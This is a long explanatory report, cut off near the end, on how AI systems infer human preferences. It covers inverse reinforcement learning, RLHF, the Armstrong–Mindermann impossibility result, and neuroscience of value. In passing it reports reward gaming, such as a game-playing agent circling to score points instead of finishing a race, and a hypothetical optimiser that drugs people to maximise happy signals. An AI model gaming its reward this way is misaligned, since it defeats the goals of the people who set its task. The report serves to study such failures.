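# What Kind of Information About Human Preferences an AI Needs for Value Learning

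## What value learning is and what it learns from

Value learning means inferring from evidence what people want, so that an AI system can act on it without programmers writing the goal by hand. The evidence is mostly behaviour, such as what people choose, buy, click on or demonstrate. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes the task for machines far more capable than people, but simpler versions are already routine. A social network that uses a person's past clicks to choose which stories to show her is estimating her preferences.

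"Value" here means anything a person cares about, from a taste in snacks to a moral conviction. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, Lambert warns that the word also has a technical sense, a numerical estimate of future reward, and that papers do not always distinguish the two.

A machine could understand what its operators want and still not act on it. Soares compares this to contraception, which people use even though they know that sex evolved for reproduction. Getting a machine to care about what its operators want is a separate engineering problem. This report covers how a machine can infer what people want, and in particular what information it needs to do so.

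### Why designers do not simply write the goal down

Designers can specify the goal directly for chess, but this approach causes problems when nobody can state the goal completely. Soares discusses an early proposal to train a simple system to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, and then have a powerful machine bring about as many of them as possible. The world that scores highest under that goal is full of mechanical dolls that trigger the recogniser. If a designer adds a rule that the emotions must come from real humans, the best plan becomes drugging people. If drugs are also banned, the best plan becomes stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly. Each rule blocks one plan, but the objective is still to maximise the number of happy signals. More generally, a system that maximises a few quantities will often push everything else to extremes, including things people care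 about that nobody thought to list.

Small versions of this have already happened. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. An AI agent playing it never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles.

The alternative is to use the approach that worked for image recognition. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, so engineers build a system that learns from labelled examples. Value learning likewise has an AI learn its goals instead of having engineers specify them, although a good outcome is much harder to label than a picture of a cat.

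### Two ways of learning a reward function

Most methods try to learn a reward function, which formally represents a person's preferences by giving higher scores to the outcomes or actions the person wants more. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function, and the system searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well.

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Optimality is an important condition in that definition, but later definitions, such as the one that opens Arora and Doshi (2021), *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, leave it out.

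Suppose a commuter cycles past two cafés every morning and stops at a third. The learner considers many candidate reward functions: she likes the third café's coffee, she likes the ride, she dislikes the queue at the first. For each candidate it works out how probable her behaviour would be if that candidate were true, and it shifts its belief towards the candidates that make the behaviour probable. In symbols,

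P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R),

where R is a reward function, P(R) is how plausible it seemed beforehand, and ∝ means "proportional to". The term P(behaviour | R) is where the psychology comes in. If the commuter weighs up her options every day, her stop at the third café is good evidence about coffee. If she has stopped there out of habit since the other two were building sites, it is evidence of very little.

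A learner could also copy what people do without inferring a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reasons for wanting the reward function instead. The system may need to outperform the people it learns from, to cope with environments where nobody has shown it what to do, or to have a goal that others can inspect.

The other main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learns from comparisons. It shaped the chatbots most people have used. As an example, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and set the results side by side. The request has no single correct answer, but a reader can say which poem she likes better. Developers collect many such judgements and fit a reward model to them, usually a neural network that takes a text and returns a number, so that the preferred text tends to get the higher number. Then they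 train the language model to produce texts that score well. The two phases can alternate, with new comparisons made on new output. Some newer methods leave out the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons.

The formula that links scores to judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as the prevalent choice:

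P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that the reader is equally likely to pick either. If A scores two points more, it predicts that the reader picks A about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's actual judgements as probable as possible.

Kaufmann and colleagues list several advantages of comparisons over demonstrations. Judging behaviour is easier than demonstrating it, so the person need not be good at the task. The system can choose what to ask. People also often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would like from a machine. For example, a driver who tailgates may want a self-driving car to keep its distance. But a comparison is still a choice, and the person making it may be tired, hurried or swayed by a confident tone.

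### Policy, planner and Boltzmann rationality

Three terms make the shared structure of these methods visible. A person's policy is the full map from situations to what she does in them. Her reward function, as above, scores how much she wants things. Her planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including every bias, habit and limit of attention. Armstrong and Mindermann write the relation as

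p(R) = π,

with p for the planner, R for the reward function and π for the policy. A learner can observe π, at least in part. It wants R. It observes neither R nor p, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even perfect knowledge of the policy does not settle the answer.

In practice, learners get round this by assuming a planner. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random error. In a formula, the probability that a person takes option a is

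P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a).

The value of an option is the reward it brings, including any later reward that results from the choice. The number β (beta) sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. If two options differ in value by one point, she picks the better one 73% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 3. For two options and β = 1, the formula is again the Bradley–Terry model.

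Only the product of β and the difference in value affects the prediction. A careful person with a mild preference therefore looks the same as a careless person with a strong one, and a learner needs separate information about β to tell them apart. RLHF normally treats β as a constant. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the Boltzmann assumption as the standard model of human decisions in RLHF, with a fixed β representing the overall noisiness of the feedback.

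The assumption is popular for decent reasons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and several other kinds of feedback all fit the same formula if the learner treats each as a choice from a set of options. They also derive the formula from the modest assumption that the person is content with a good enough result on average. Of all the patterns of choice that reach a given average reward, the Boltzmann pattern is the one that assumes nothing further about her. Other models of noisy choice are also reasonable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions random-utility models, common in marketing research, in which the value of each option varies from moment to moment and the person takes whichever is highest at the time.

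Many human errors are systematic, so a learner that assumes they are random can misread a person's preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that treats her lapses as random noise will soon conclude that she likes smoking and doesn't want to stop, because noise would not produce the same lapse three hundred times. It may still predict her smoking very accurately, even though it is wrong about what she wants.

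### Fruit in the morning, cake in the evening

A woman's workplace canteen takes orders in the morning for the evening. On Monday morning she orders fruit, but that evening the counter also has cake, and she chooses the cake. The same thing happens on Tuesday and Wednesday. This smaller case is more useful than smoking because it is less obvious what she prefers.

Her behaviour fits several stories:

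- She wants to eat fruit, and each evening the cake in front of her gets the better of her.
- She wants cake, and orders fruit because colleagues can see the order form or because she likes to think of herself as a person who eats fruit.
- She wants fruit in the morning and cake in the evening, and neither choice is a mistake.
- She misjudges how hungry she will be, and would order cake if she knew.

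An assistant that places her order on Thursday should act differently depending on which story is true. Under the first, it might ask the canteen to keep the cake out of sight, but under the second, that would be irritating and paternalistic. A learner that weights all six choices equally counts three for fruit and three for cake, which gives it no reason to favour one story over another.

The pattern is familiar. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack to be delivered at a set time one week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate, crisps and nuts. When the week was up, everyone could choose again. About 70 of the 99 people who had picked fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit, a difference that doesn't look like random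 error.

Other studies found smaller effects in the same direction. In a Dutch study of 585 people, reported by Live Science in *Snacks Overpower Our Best Intentions*, 27% of those who had said they would take a healthy snack switched when the snacks arrived. In *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating*, VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein (2016) found that lunches ordered ahead had about 10% fewer calories than lunches ordered to eat right away.

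Psychologists disagree about the cause, or at least about the mixture of causes. People may give extra weight to whatever they can have at once. They may fail to imagine being hungry when they are not. They may also think of distant meals in general terms, such as "healthy", and of imminent ones in terms of taste. Read and van Leeuwen could test the hunger explanation because one group chose while hungry both times. Those people knew what hunger felt like when they made the first choice, and most of the few who had picked fruit still switched, so misjudged hunger cannot fully explain the switch. Even a complete explanation of why the woman switches to cake would not settle whether the morning order or the evening one should count as what she wants.

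More information might help, and a learner could look for it in quite different places:

- Choices: if someone offers to take the cake off the counter in advance, her yes or no is a choice about her own later choices.
- Statements: she can say what she wants and whether she regrets the cake, although, as Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes, what people say and what they do often come apart.
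- Ratings: she can score the fruit and the cake from one to ten, before eating and again an hour afterwards.
- Response times: a long hesitation at the counter suggests a close call, and an immediate grab suggests a clear winner or a habit.
- Brain recordings: electrodes on the scalp or a scanner can record her brain's activity while she looks at the two plates, and a statistical model can estimate from the recording how much she wants or enjoys each.
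- Psychological theory: research on how people in general decide, feel and err can tell the learner which of the stories is common and what signs distinguish it.

A value learner seems to need more than observed behavior. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more than they will ever have a chance to show through their actions, so a learner has to predict most of a person's values from a small sample.

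Brain recordings and psychological theory are the most ambitious items on the list. A recording adds data about this particular woman, taken nearer to whatever produces her choices, while a psychological theory is a claim about people in general that the learner can use to interpret the data it already has. Would an AI learning what people want gain more from measurements of the brain or from models of the mind?

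Who does the interpreting may also matter. A friend who watched the woman for three days would probably form a view, and other friends might well share it. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people judge one another to be irrational and that these judgements often agree, which suggests that people bring the same assumptions. A friend has also been hungry at six in the evening and broken a resolution. An AI has not, so a model of human psychology that works well between people may not work when the interpreter is an AI.

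## Why behaviour alone cannot settle what a person prefers

An assistant that cannot tell whether the woman in the canteen wants fruit or cake could watch her for longer, or in more varied situations. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether more observation would help by supposing that the learner already knows a person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and also knows how the world responds to each action. This learner has all the behavioural evidence there could be and can predict her perfectly, so it would learn nothing from watching her further.

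The policy already includes the results of many tests an observer might think of, such as whether she would accept an offer to hide the cake, or whether she would still order fruit if no colleague could see the form.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

In this framework a person is a pair (p, R), a planner and a reward function, and a pair is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. The learner has to pick the right pair from the compatible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives.

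Suppose a woman orders fruit on a form but takes cake at the counter. Her behaviour fits even the claim that she wants above all to go hungry, provided that her planner, the process that turns her preferences into actions, produces those two choices whatever she wants. Such a planner is implausible, but nothing she does is evidence against it.

A learner could rule out that one planner, but this would hardly help. Suppose there are two situations, the morning form and the evening counter, and in each she can choose fruit or cake and prefers one of them. That makes four possible sets of preferences and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to every set of preferences, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 planners. For each set of preferences, exactly 64 of them lead to fruit on the form and cake at the counter. If a learner treats all 256 as equally likely, seeing her make those choices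 will not change its beliefs about her preferences.

The same gap appears in the formula for updating beliefs about R. The learner needs the probability of the behaviour given R, which is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summed over all planners p.

This has no value until someone supplies P(p), the plausibility of each planner.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is harmless, because doubling every score in R, or adding ten points to each, doesn't change what the person prefers. The second arises when behaviour in one environment fits more than one version of R, but behaviour in other environments would settle which is right. For example, a commuter who never meets a queue doesn't show how she feels about queues, but watching her somewhere busier would. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that arises because the person may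 be irrational in unknown ways, and more observation cannot resolve it. They connect it to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

### How costly a wrong guess can be

If the assistant cannot learn R, it might at least hedge. The usual measure of how well it does is regret, the difference between the best total reward it could have obtained and the total it did obtain:

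Reg(π, R) = (best possible value under R) − (value of π under R).

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues studied a robot whose reward readings may be false. They proved a bound that also applies to an assistant that learns preferences from behaviour alone. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret that any policy could suffer under any reward function.

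The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite, which replaces a reward of r, between 0 and 1, with 1 − r. Suppose the assistant places ten orders, each for fruit or cake, and the woman values either fruit at one point and cake at zero, or the reverse. If the assistant orders fruit k times, it loses 10 − k points in the first case and k points in the second. These losses always add up to ten, so at least one of them is five or more, which is at least half the ten points that the worst possible policy loses.

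A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS submission pointed out that this bound was not new, and that their main contribution was the result about simplicity described below. The bound also concerns only the worst case. An assistant with good reason to think that fruit was nine times as likely could order fruit and expect to do well, but those odds would have to come from something other than her behaviour.

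### Three absurd explanations that fit perfectly

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. To show why this fails for preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that all reproduce the woman's behaviour exactly.

| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses | What an assistant should pick for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner with zero reward, (p_π, 0) | Nothing. Every outcome scores 0. | She follows π whatever she wants. | Anything |
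| Greedy planner, (p_g, R_π) | Whatever she does. Fruit on the form and cake at the counter score 1, and the alternatives score 0. | She takes the option with the highest immediate reward. | Fruit on the form, cake at the counter |
| Anti-greedy planner, (−p_g, −R_π) | The opposite of whatever she does. Fruit on the form and cake at the counter score −1, and the alternatives score 0. | She takes the option with the lowest immediate reward. | Cake on the form, fruit at the counter |

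The greedy pair resembles the sensible explanation in which neither choice is a mistake, but it implies that nothing else she does is a mistake either. If she ticks the wrong box and orders liver, then on this account she wanted liver at that moment. With the anti-greedy planner, everything she does is a mistake.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of something. Favouring short programs is a formal version of Occam's razor. It normally lets learners get around "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other without assumptions about the world. Any number could follow 2, 4, 6, 8, but a learner that favours short programs will predict 10.

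With planners and rewards, the rescue fails. Any compatible pair can generate the policy, because running p on R gives π. So whatever the shortest compatible pair is, a few more lines of code will turn it into a degenerate one: run the pair to get π, then attach a reward of zero, or a reward of one point for doing what π does. If the extra lines have length at most c, then

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

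for every compatible pair (p, R), where K is the length of the shortest program. The same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. The absurd explanations are therefore always within c of the simplest explanation there is.

A second result is that every sensible explanation has a mirror image that predicts the same behaviour. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats a reward function R the way p would treat −R. If p(R) = π, then −p(−R) = π too, because the two minus signs cancel. In one story, the woman wants fruit but gives in whenever cake is in front of her. In the mirror image, she wants cake, reliably orders whatever she wants less when she fills in a form, and takes the cake at the counter only because it is there. The program for this second story is hardly any longer than the program for the first, even though nobody would believe it of her.

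In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares general relativity with a theory in which angels push particles around exactly as general relativity would predict. No data can shift the odds between the two, but this doesn't matter in physics because both give the same predictions. Two explanations of a woman's behaviour can also make identical predictions, but an assistant that accepts one will give her fruit and an assistant that accepts the other will give her cake.

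Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a measure that also penalises slow programs. The indifferent pair still easily counts as simple, since it runs about as fast as the policy itself, and so do the other two if the planner has access to the reward function's code. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, while requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy pair. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This excludes all three pairs but still allows mixtures of them, in which the woman could be indifferent in the mornings and greedy in the evenings.

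### The proofs and the conjecture

The results about simplicity depend on the programming language. The proofs assume a "reasonable" language, in which short programs can do things such as apply a planner to a reward function or negate the reward function. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation of the woman's behaviour is the single character 0 and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Switching between any two languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

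*The Wrong Razor* (2026) takes this dependence further. Given a finite list of hypotheses, any set of starting beliefs that rules none of them out is equivalent, to within a factor of two, to a preference for short descriptions in some code. Someone who thinks temptation is common and perverse form-filling is rare could write a code with a short word for temptation, and her assumptions about psychology would then look like a preference for simplicity.

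The size of c also matters. If every extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, a difference of ten bits gives odds of about a thousand to one. So if c is large, an explanation can count as "among the simplest" and still be far less probable than the simplest one. The reviewer who questioned the regret bound also complained that the constants in the submitted version might be large, and asked for an upper limit.

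Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. A critic could reply that the woman's behaviour may really come from her wants and a faulty planner. The shortest program for her policy might then consist of those two parts and an instruction to combine them. The degenerate pairs are built from the policy, so they would have to contain that program and add something to it. A learner that tried shorter programs first would therefore find the sensible pair before the degenerate ones.

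The argument for the conjecture is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about biases. In one cited experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner has to specify the size of this effect for each product and each person, while the degenerate pairs contain no such detail.

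Some researchers also argue that people disagree about what is rational, so even a sensible account of someone's preferences and rationality partly reflects the views of whoever drew it up. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviours in systematically different ways. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People have tried to formulate a theory of human rationality for thousands of years, but no one has produced a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

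Armstrong later argued more briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* (2021) that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her full policy does. This does not quite establish the conjecture, because more facts do not always need a longer program. For example, a program that lists the first thousand prime numbers also determines their sum. The conjecture depends on whether some short rule could derive a person's biases from her policy. Nobody has found such a rule, but nobody has had a complete human policy to test one on.

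The mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation is the shortest, it may be only a few bits shorter than the opposite explanation, and a different choice of language could make the opposite explanation shorter.

### Goals that are worth having

Kosoy, a mathematician working on a general theory of agents, argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that behaviour can reveal goals. Her proposal uses simplicity differently. Roughly, and assuming the learner already knows what the person believes, it scores a proposed goal by taking the length of the shortest program that would achieve the goal as well as the person does, then subtracting the length of the goal. A goal scores well if it is short to state but only a long program could achieve it that well. The greedy pair's goal, "do exactly what this woman does", scores about zero because stating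 it takes as long as describing the woman's behaviour.

This answers the greedy pair well but leaves other problems open. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two goals, the goals must agree in all but minor respects. She then added a note that the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions might be true. She also expects the inference to become nearly perfect only as the person approaches ideal agency, and someone who eats the cake she had resolved to avoid is far from that. Her framework excludes the mirror-image explanations because it considers only goals that the person's behaviour achieves well. It is reasonable to assume that people achieve their goals well, but this is an assumption about the planner that the policy alone does not establish.

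### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs of this kind normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a person's values or biases that cannot be learned from observation alone. Examples include "people mostly get what they want" and "regret is a sign of a mistake". Boltzmann rationality is a very strong normative assumption. They would like to find a minimal set of assumptions that makes it possible to infer the rest from data, and they think people must already share some.

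Everitt and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* similarly assumes that a robot's reward readings are reliable in some situations, such as when it is back in the laboratory. The equivalent in the canteen would be to trust the morning form because the woman fills it in calmly. That would settle the matter in favour of fruit, but only because someone had decided that calm choices count for more. The paper also found cases where two natural kinds of learner did almost as badly as possible, even with a limit on how many readings could be false. It recommends feedback that lets the learner check the reward in one situation from another, such as stories or a supervisor's later evaluation.

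Knowing the planner exactly would not always be enough either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how much of the reward function stays ambiguous under each of the most common models of behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) deals with people who give too much weight to the near future. In many environments, even a learner that knows the exact form of this bias cannot infer from a person's behaviour what they would do without it.

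Suppose the woman counts anything she will feel an hour from now at half its value, and the learner knows this. Cake gives her three points of pleasure immediately. Fruit gives her either two points immediately or four points an hour later. In both cases, fruit is worth two points to her when she chooses, so she takes the cake, and the learner can't tell from her choice which case is true. Without the bias, she would still choose cake in the first case but would choose fruit in the second. Asking her an hour later how she feels might distinguish the cases, if the learner can assume she answers truthfully.

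Partial knowledge can still be useful. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) looks at a related ambiguity, in what an AI agent believes about how its environment works. It works out which actions the beliefs that fit the agent's past behaviour would allow in changed conditions, without listing every such set of beliefs. An assistant could take the same approach to a person's preferences and act freely where all the plausible explanations agree, though they don't agree in the canteen example.

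### What looking inside would add

All of this concerns behaviour, and an obvious next step is to examine how the person works internally. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can find out what the agent would do in any situation. White-box access also reveals the agent's internal modules and the connections between them. Structured white-box access adds labels that identify which module holds beliefs, which holds preferences and which selects actions.

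Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so observing a system's inputs and outputs does not determine its internal mechanism. Armstrong thinks simplicity works well for choosing among the possible mechanisms. An engineer who wants to control a machine can use the simplest mechanism that reproduces its behaviour and leave out any parts that do nothing.

He argues that simplicity does not help with the next step, from mechanism to labels. Suppose a diagram has two modules that receive information from the senses and feed into a third, which selects actions. Someone could label the first two "beliefs" and "preferences", then swap the labels, and the diagram would be just as simple. Someone could also shrink those two modules to wires and call everything else the action selector. This labelling is simpler than a sensible one because nobody has to specify where each module ends.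 It is also nearly the same as the indifferent planner, which has no preferences and whose behaviour comes entirely from the selector. If the label "preferences" covers the rest of the agent instead, the result is the greedy or the anti-greedy planner.

An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives an example implemented in code. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Bob can beat it only if he has the last two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and think, based on the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

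Looking inside Alice does not settle what she wants, because the answer depends on how a variable in her program is labelled. In one program, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half, so she seems to want to lose. But if the variable labelled as her chance of winning is really her chance of losing, then the second Alice has taken Bob's confidence for a bluff and wants his money. The program runs the same way under either label.

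The circuits in a brain do not come labelled as beliefs, preferences or biases. Suppose scientists had a complete wiring diagram of the brain of the woman in the canteen, showing one circuit that drives her hand towards the cake and another that was active while she filled in the form. They could call the cake circuit "temptation" and the form circuit "preference", or they could call the cake circuit "preference" and the form circuit "worry about what colleagues think", without changing any connection in the diagram. Further measurement can fill in more of the diagram, but the labels have to come from some theory of what beliefs, preferences and biases are like.

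Armstrong suggests what such a theory might contain. Preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, so new information should affect a preference module less. A red face and shouting indicate anger. A sudden change in someone's preferences usually comes with a personal crisis. Each of these assumptions rules out some labellings, and someone has to add it explicitly, as a teacher adds labels to training examples. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, he suggests that if an AI already understood human concepts, pointing it to a collection of psychology research and telling it to treat the findings as roughly true might be enough.

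### Would a good predictor find preferences anyway?

A commenter on *Learning human preferences* objected that Armstrong had overestimated how much labels add to the length of a description. Programmers divide code into reusable parts because this makes it shorter, and marking where each part ends adds very little. A description of a person that separates her preferences from everything else might therefore be shorter than one that does not. The commenter's example was a hockey match. When the teams switch ends for the second period, every player starts skating the other way. An observer who has separated what the teams want from how they play only needs to change which net each team is aiming at, while someone with an undivided description of their movements has to start again. If people find the idea of preferences this useful for prediction, an AI probably would too.

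Armstrong replied that the best division for shortening a description is unlikely to be the best one for picking out preferences. People find it easy to separate preferences from the rest because they have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. An agent without one might not find the division simple, though Armstrong conceded that it might and said the question needed empirical study. He calls the two possibilities the optimistic and the pessimistic scenario.

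In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong adds that the two divisions have different purposes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people treat something as an agent with beliefs and desires because this helps them predict what it will do. Armstrong wants to identify people's preferences in order to satisfy them, and a division that predicts very well may not be good enough for that.

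The objection does make the degenerate pairs less of a practical worry. A learner with limited memory cannot store a separate entry for everything the woman might do, so it will look for patterns such as a liking for sweet things, a concern about health and a weakness for whatever is in front of her. But the hockey example makes the step from patterns to preferences look easier than it is, because a hockey team has one obvious aim. A model of the woman could have separate parts for sweetness, health and temptation, and predict her perfectly, without indicating which parts an assistant should serve and which it should help her overcome.

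## Whether a preference is a thing in the brain or an interpretation of the person

A brain recording can reveal whether a person prefers fruit or cake only if something in their brain is that preference, or at least reliably accompanies it. Researchers disagree about whether there is such a thing. Many neuroscientists think the brain gives every option a score. Some people who write about AI look for values in feelings, or in concepts that people learn from their culture. Others think a preference is a description of the whole person and can't be found by looking at neurons. Each view implies that a value learner should measure something different.

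### A common scale for fruit and cake

Someone choosing a cake in a bakery has to weigh icing, size and price against each other. *Under construction* (2020) sets out the simplest account, in which the brain combines everything that matters about each cake into one number and then compares the numbers. Neuroeconomists, who study the brain during economic choices, call the scale for these numbers a common currency because it would also cover fruit, money and an hour's rest. Economists had long assumed a single scale, since consistent choices require one. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) describes the excitement when neuroscientists began to find brain activity that varied with value on this scale.

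Most of the evidence concerns two neighbouring areas, the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline. In a typical experiment, a monkey chooses between different amounts of two juices. If it chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, the experimenters infer that grape is worth three times as much to it, then look for neurons whose firing follows these inferred values. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that as monkeys became sated on particular rewards, the neurons' responses changed in line with the drop in value inferred from the monkeys' choices.

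Human brain scans provide similar evidence. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024) reviews a study in which one ventromedial region tracked the value people put on snacks, trinkets and money. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), which questions the idea that the brain uses a common currency for value, lists similar results for smells, attractive faces and natural scenes.

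A stored score for each option would be close to the reward function that a value learner is trying to infer. An assistant with access to the woman's brain could read her scores for fruit and cake in the morning and evening. In the evening it would probably find a higher score for cake, because experimenters identify value signals by how well they match choices. A signal that predicts what she takes will favour cake even if she takes it because she gives in to temptation.

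Measuring more of the circuit might help. According to *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* (2022), another frontal area, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, alters the ventromedial value signal when people exercise self-control. An assistant could check whether this influence weakens by the evening. Someone would still have to decide that the assistant should act on the score measured when self-control is at work.

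### Choosing without scores

Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), doubt that the brain normally computes the values of options. By "value" they mean a number that doesn't depend on what else is on offer, in units that apply to every kind of good. They accept that the brain can work out such numbers when it needs to, but argue that most choices don't require them. For example, a thirsty person can tell that an orange will help more than a car without assigning a value to either.

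Economists usually claim only that people behave as if they compared values. Milton Friedman's example was a billiards player who makes excellent shots as if he had mastered geometry. People can also choose by simpler methods. In the "priority heuristic", a person compares the options on one attribute, stops if that decides the choice, and otherwise moves on to the next attribute. The woman may compare on health when she fills in the form and on taste at the counter, and so choose fruit and later cake without giving either an overall score. Laboratory studies offer some support for the use of such methods. When people can decide which facts to look up, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before turning to another.

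A brain can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Hayden and Niv's example is the actor-critic model, which some neuroscientists think resembles learning in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. The critic estimates how good a situation is overall. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action when the result beats the critic's estimate, and less likely when the result falls short. Suppose four actions bring one, two, three and three drops of juice. The actor's tendencies may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it always takes the third action. These tendencies don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

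One experiment they cite suggests that people learn partly in this way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second. They tended to choose the one that sometimes punished them, apparently because they had got used to picking it and passing over the other.

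Hayden and Niv also read the recordings differently. In an early monkey study, orbitofrontal neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think it more likely that this signal reflects a comparison the brain has already made than that neurons, which can fire only so fast, are adjusting to the range of rewards on offer. They propose a stricter test, which they knew of nobody having run, in which two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together should produce the same response as one offer of 0.2 ml. The deeper obstacle, in their view, is that showing that neurons carry value and not just preference would require a case where the two differ, but researchers only know an animal's values from its preferences.

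Supporters of the common scale can point to experiments that interfere with the brain. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites electrical stimulation studies as evidence that the values encoded in the orbitofrontal cortex help cause choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) also concludes that the area helps compare options. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports that switching off part of this cortex made mice choose erratically between juices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018) found that switching off the medial part in rats didn't change what they chose. The same group had earlier switched off the lateral part, with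 the same result.

Even the positive results mainly show that the orbitofrontal cortex takes part in choosing, which it could do without holding a fixed score for each option. The human brain may contain both signals that track an option's value and signals that depend on earlier options. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023), epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes reported how much they valued each snack in a series. Activity at some orbitofrontal sites rose with the value of the current snack, while signals at other sites depended on the snacks that had come before.

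In the canteen example, this means checking that a score exists before trying to read it. An assistant could record the woman's response to cake when it is next to fruit, and again when it is next to something better. If the response changes a great deal, it isn't a fixed score. If she takes cake out of habit, or because she compares only taste, then a record of what she looks at, and in what order, would explain more than a search for her valuation.

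### Values as feelings attached to ideas

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has found reward. He draws on the technical sense of "value" in reinforcement learning, where a system stores estimates of future reward in a value function. He suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that a concept carries, so that people come to value the concept for its own sake.

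Affect spreads much as such estimates would. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation where a friend might suggest one.

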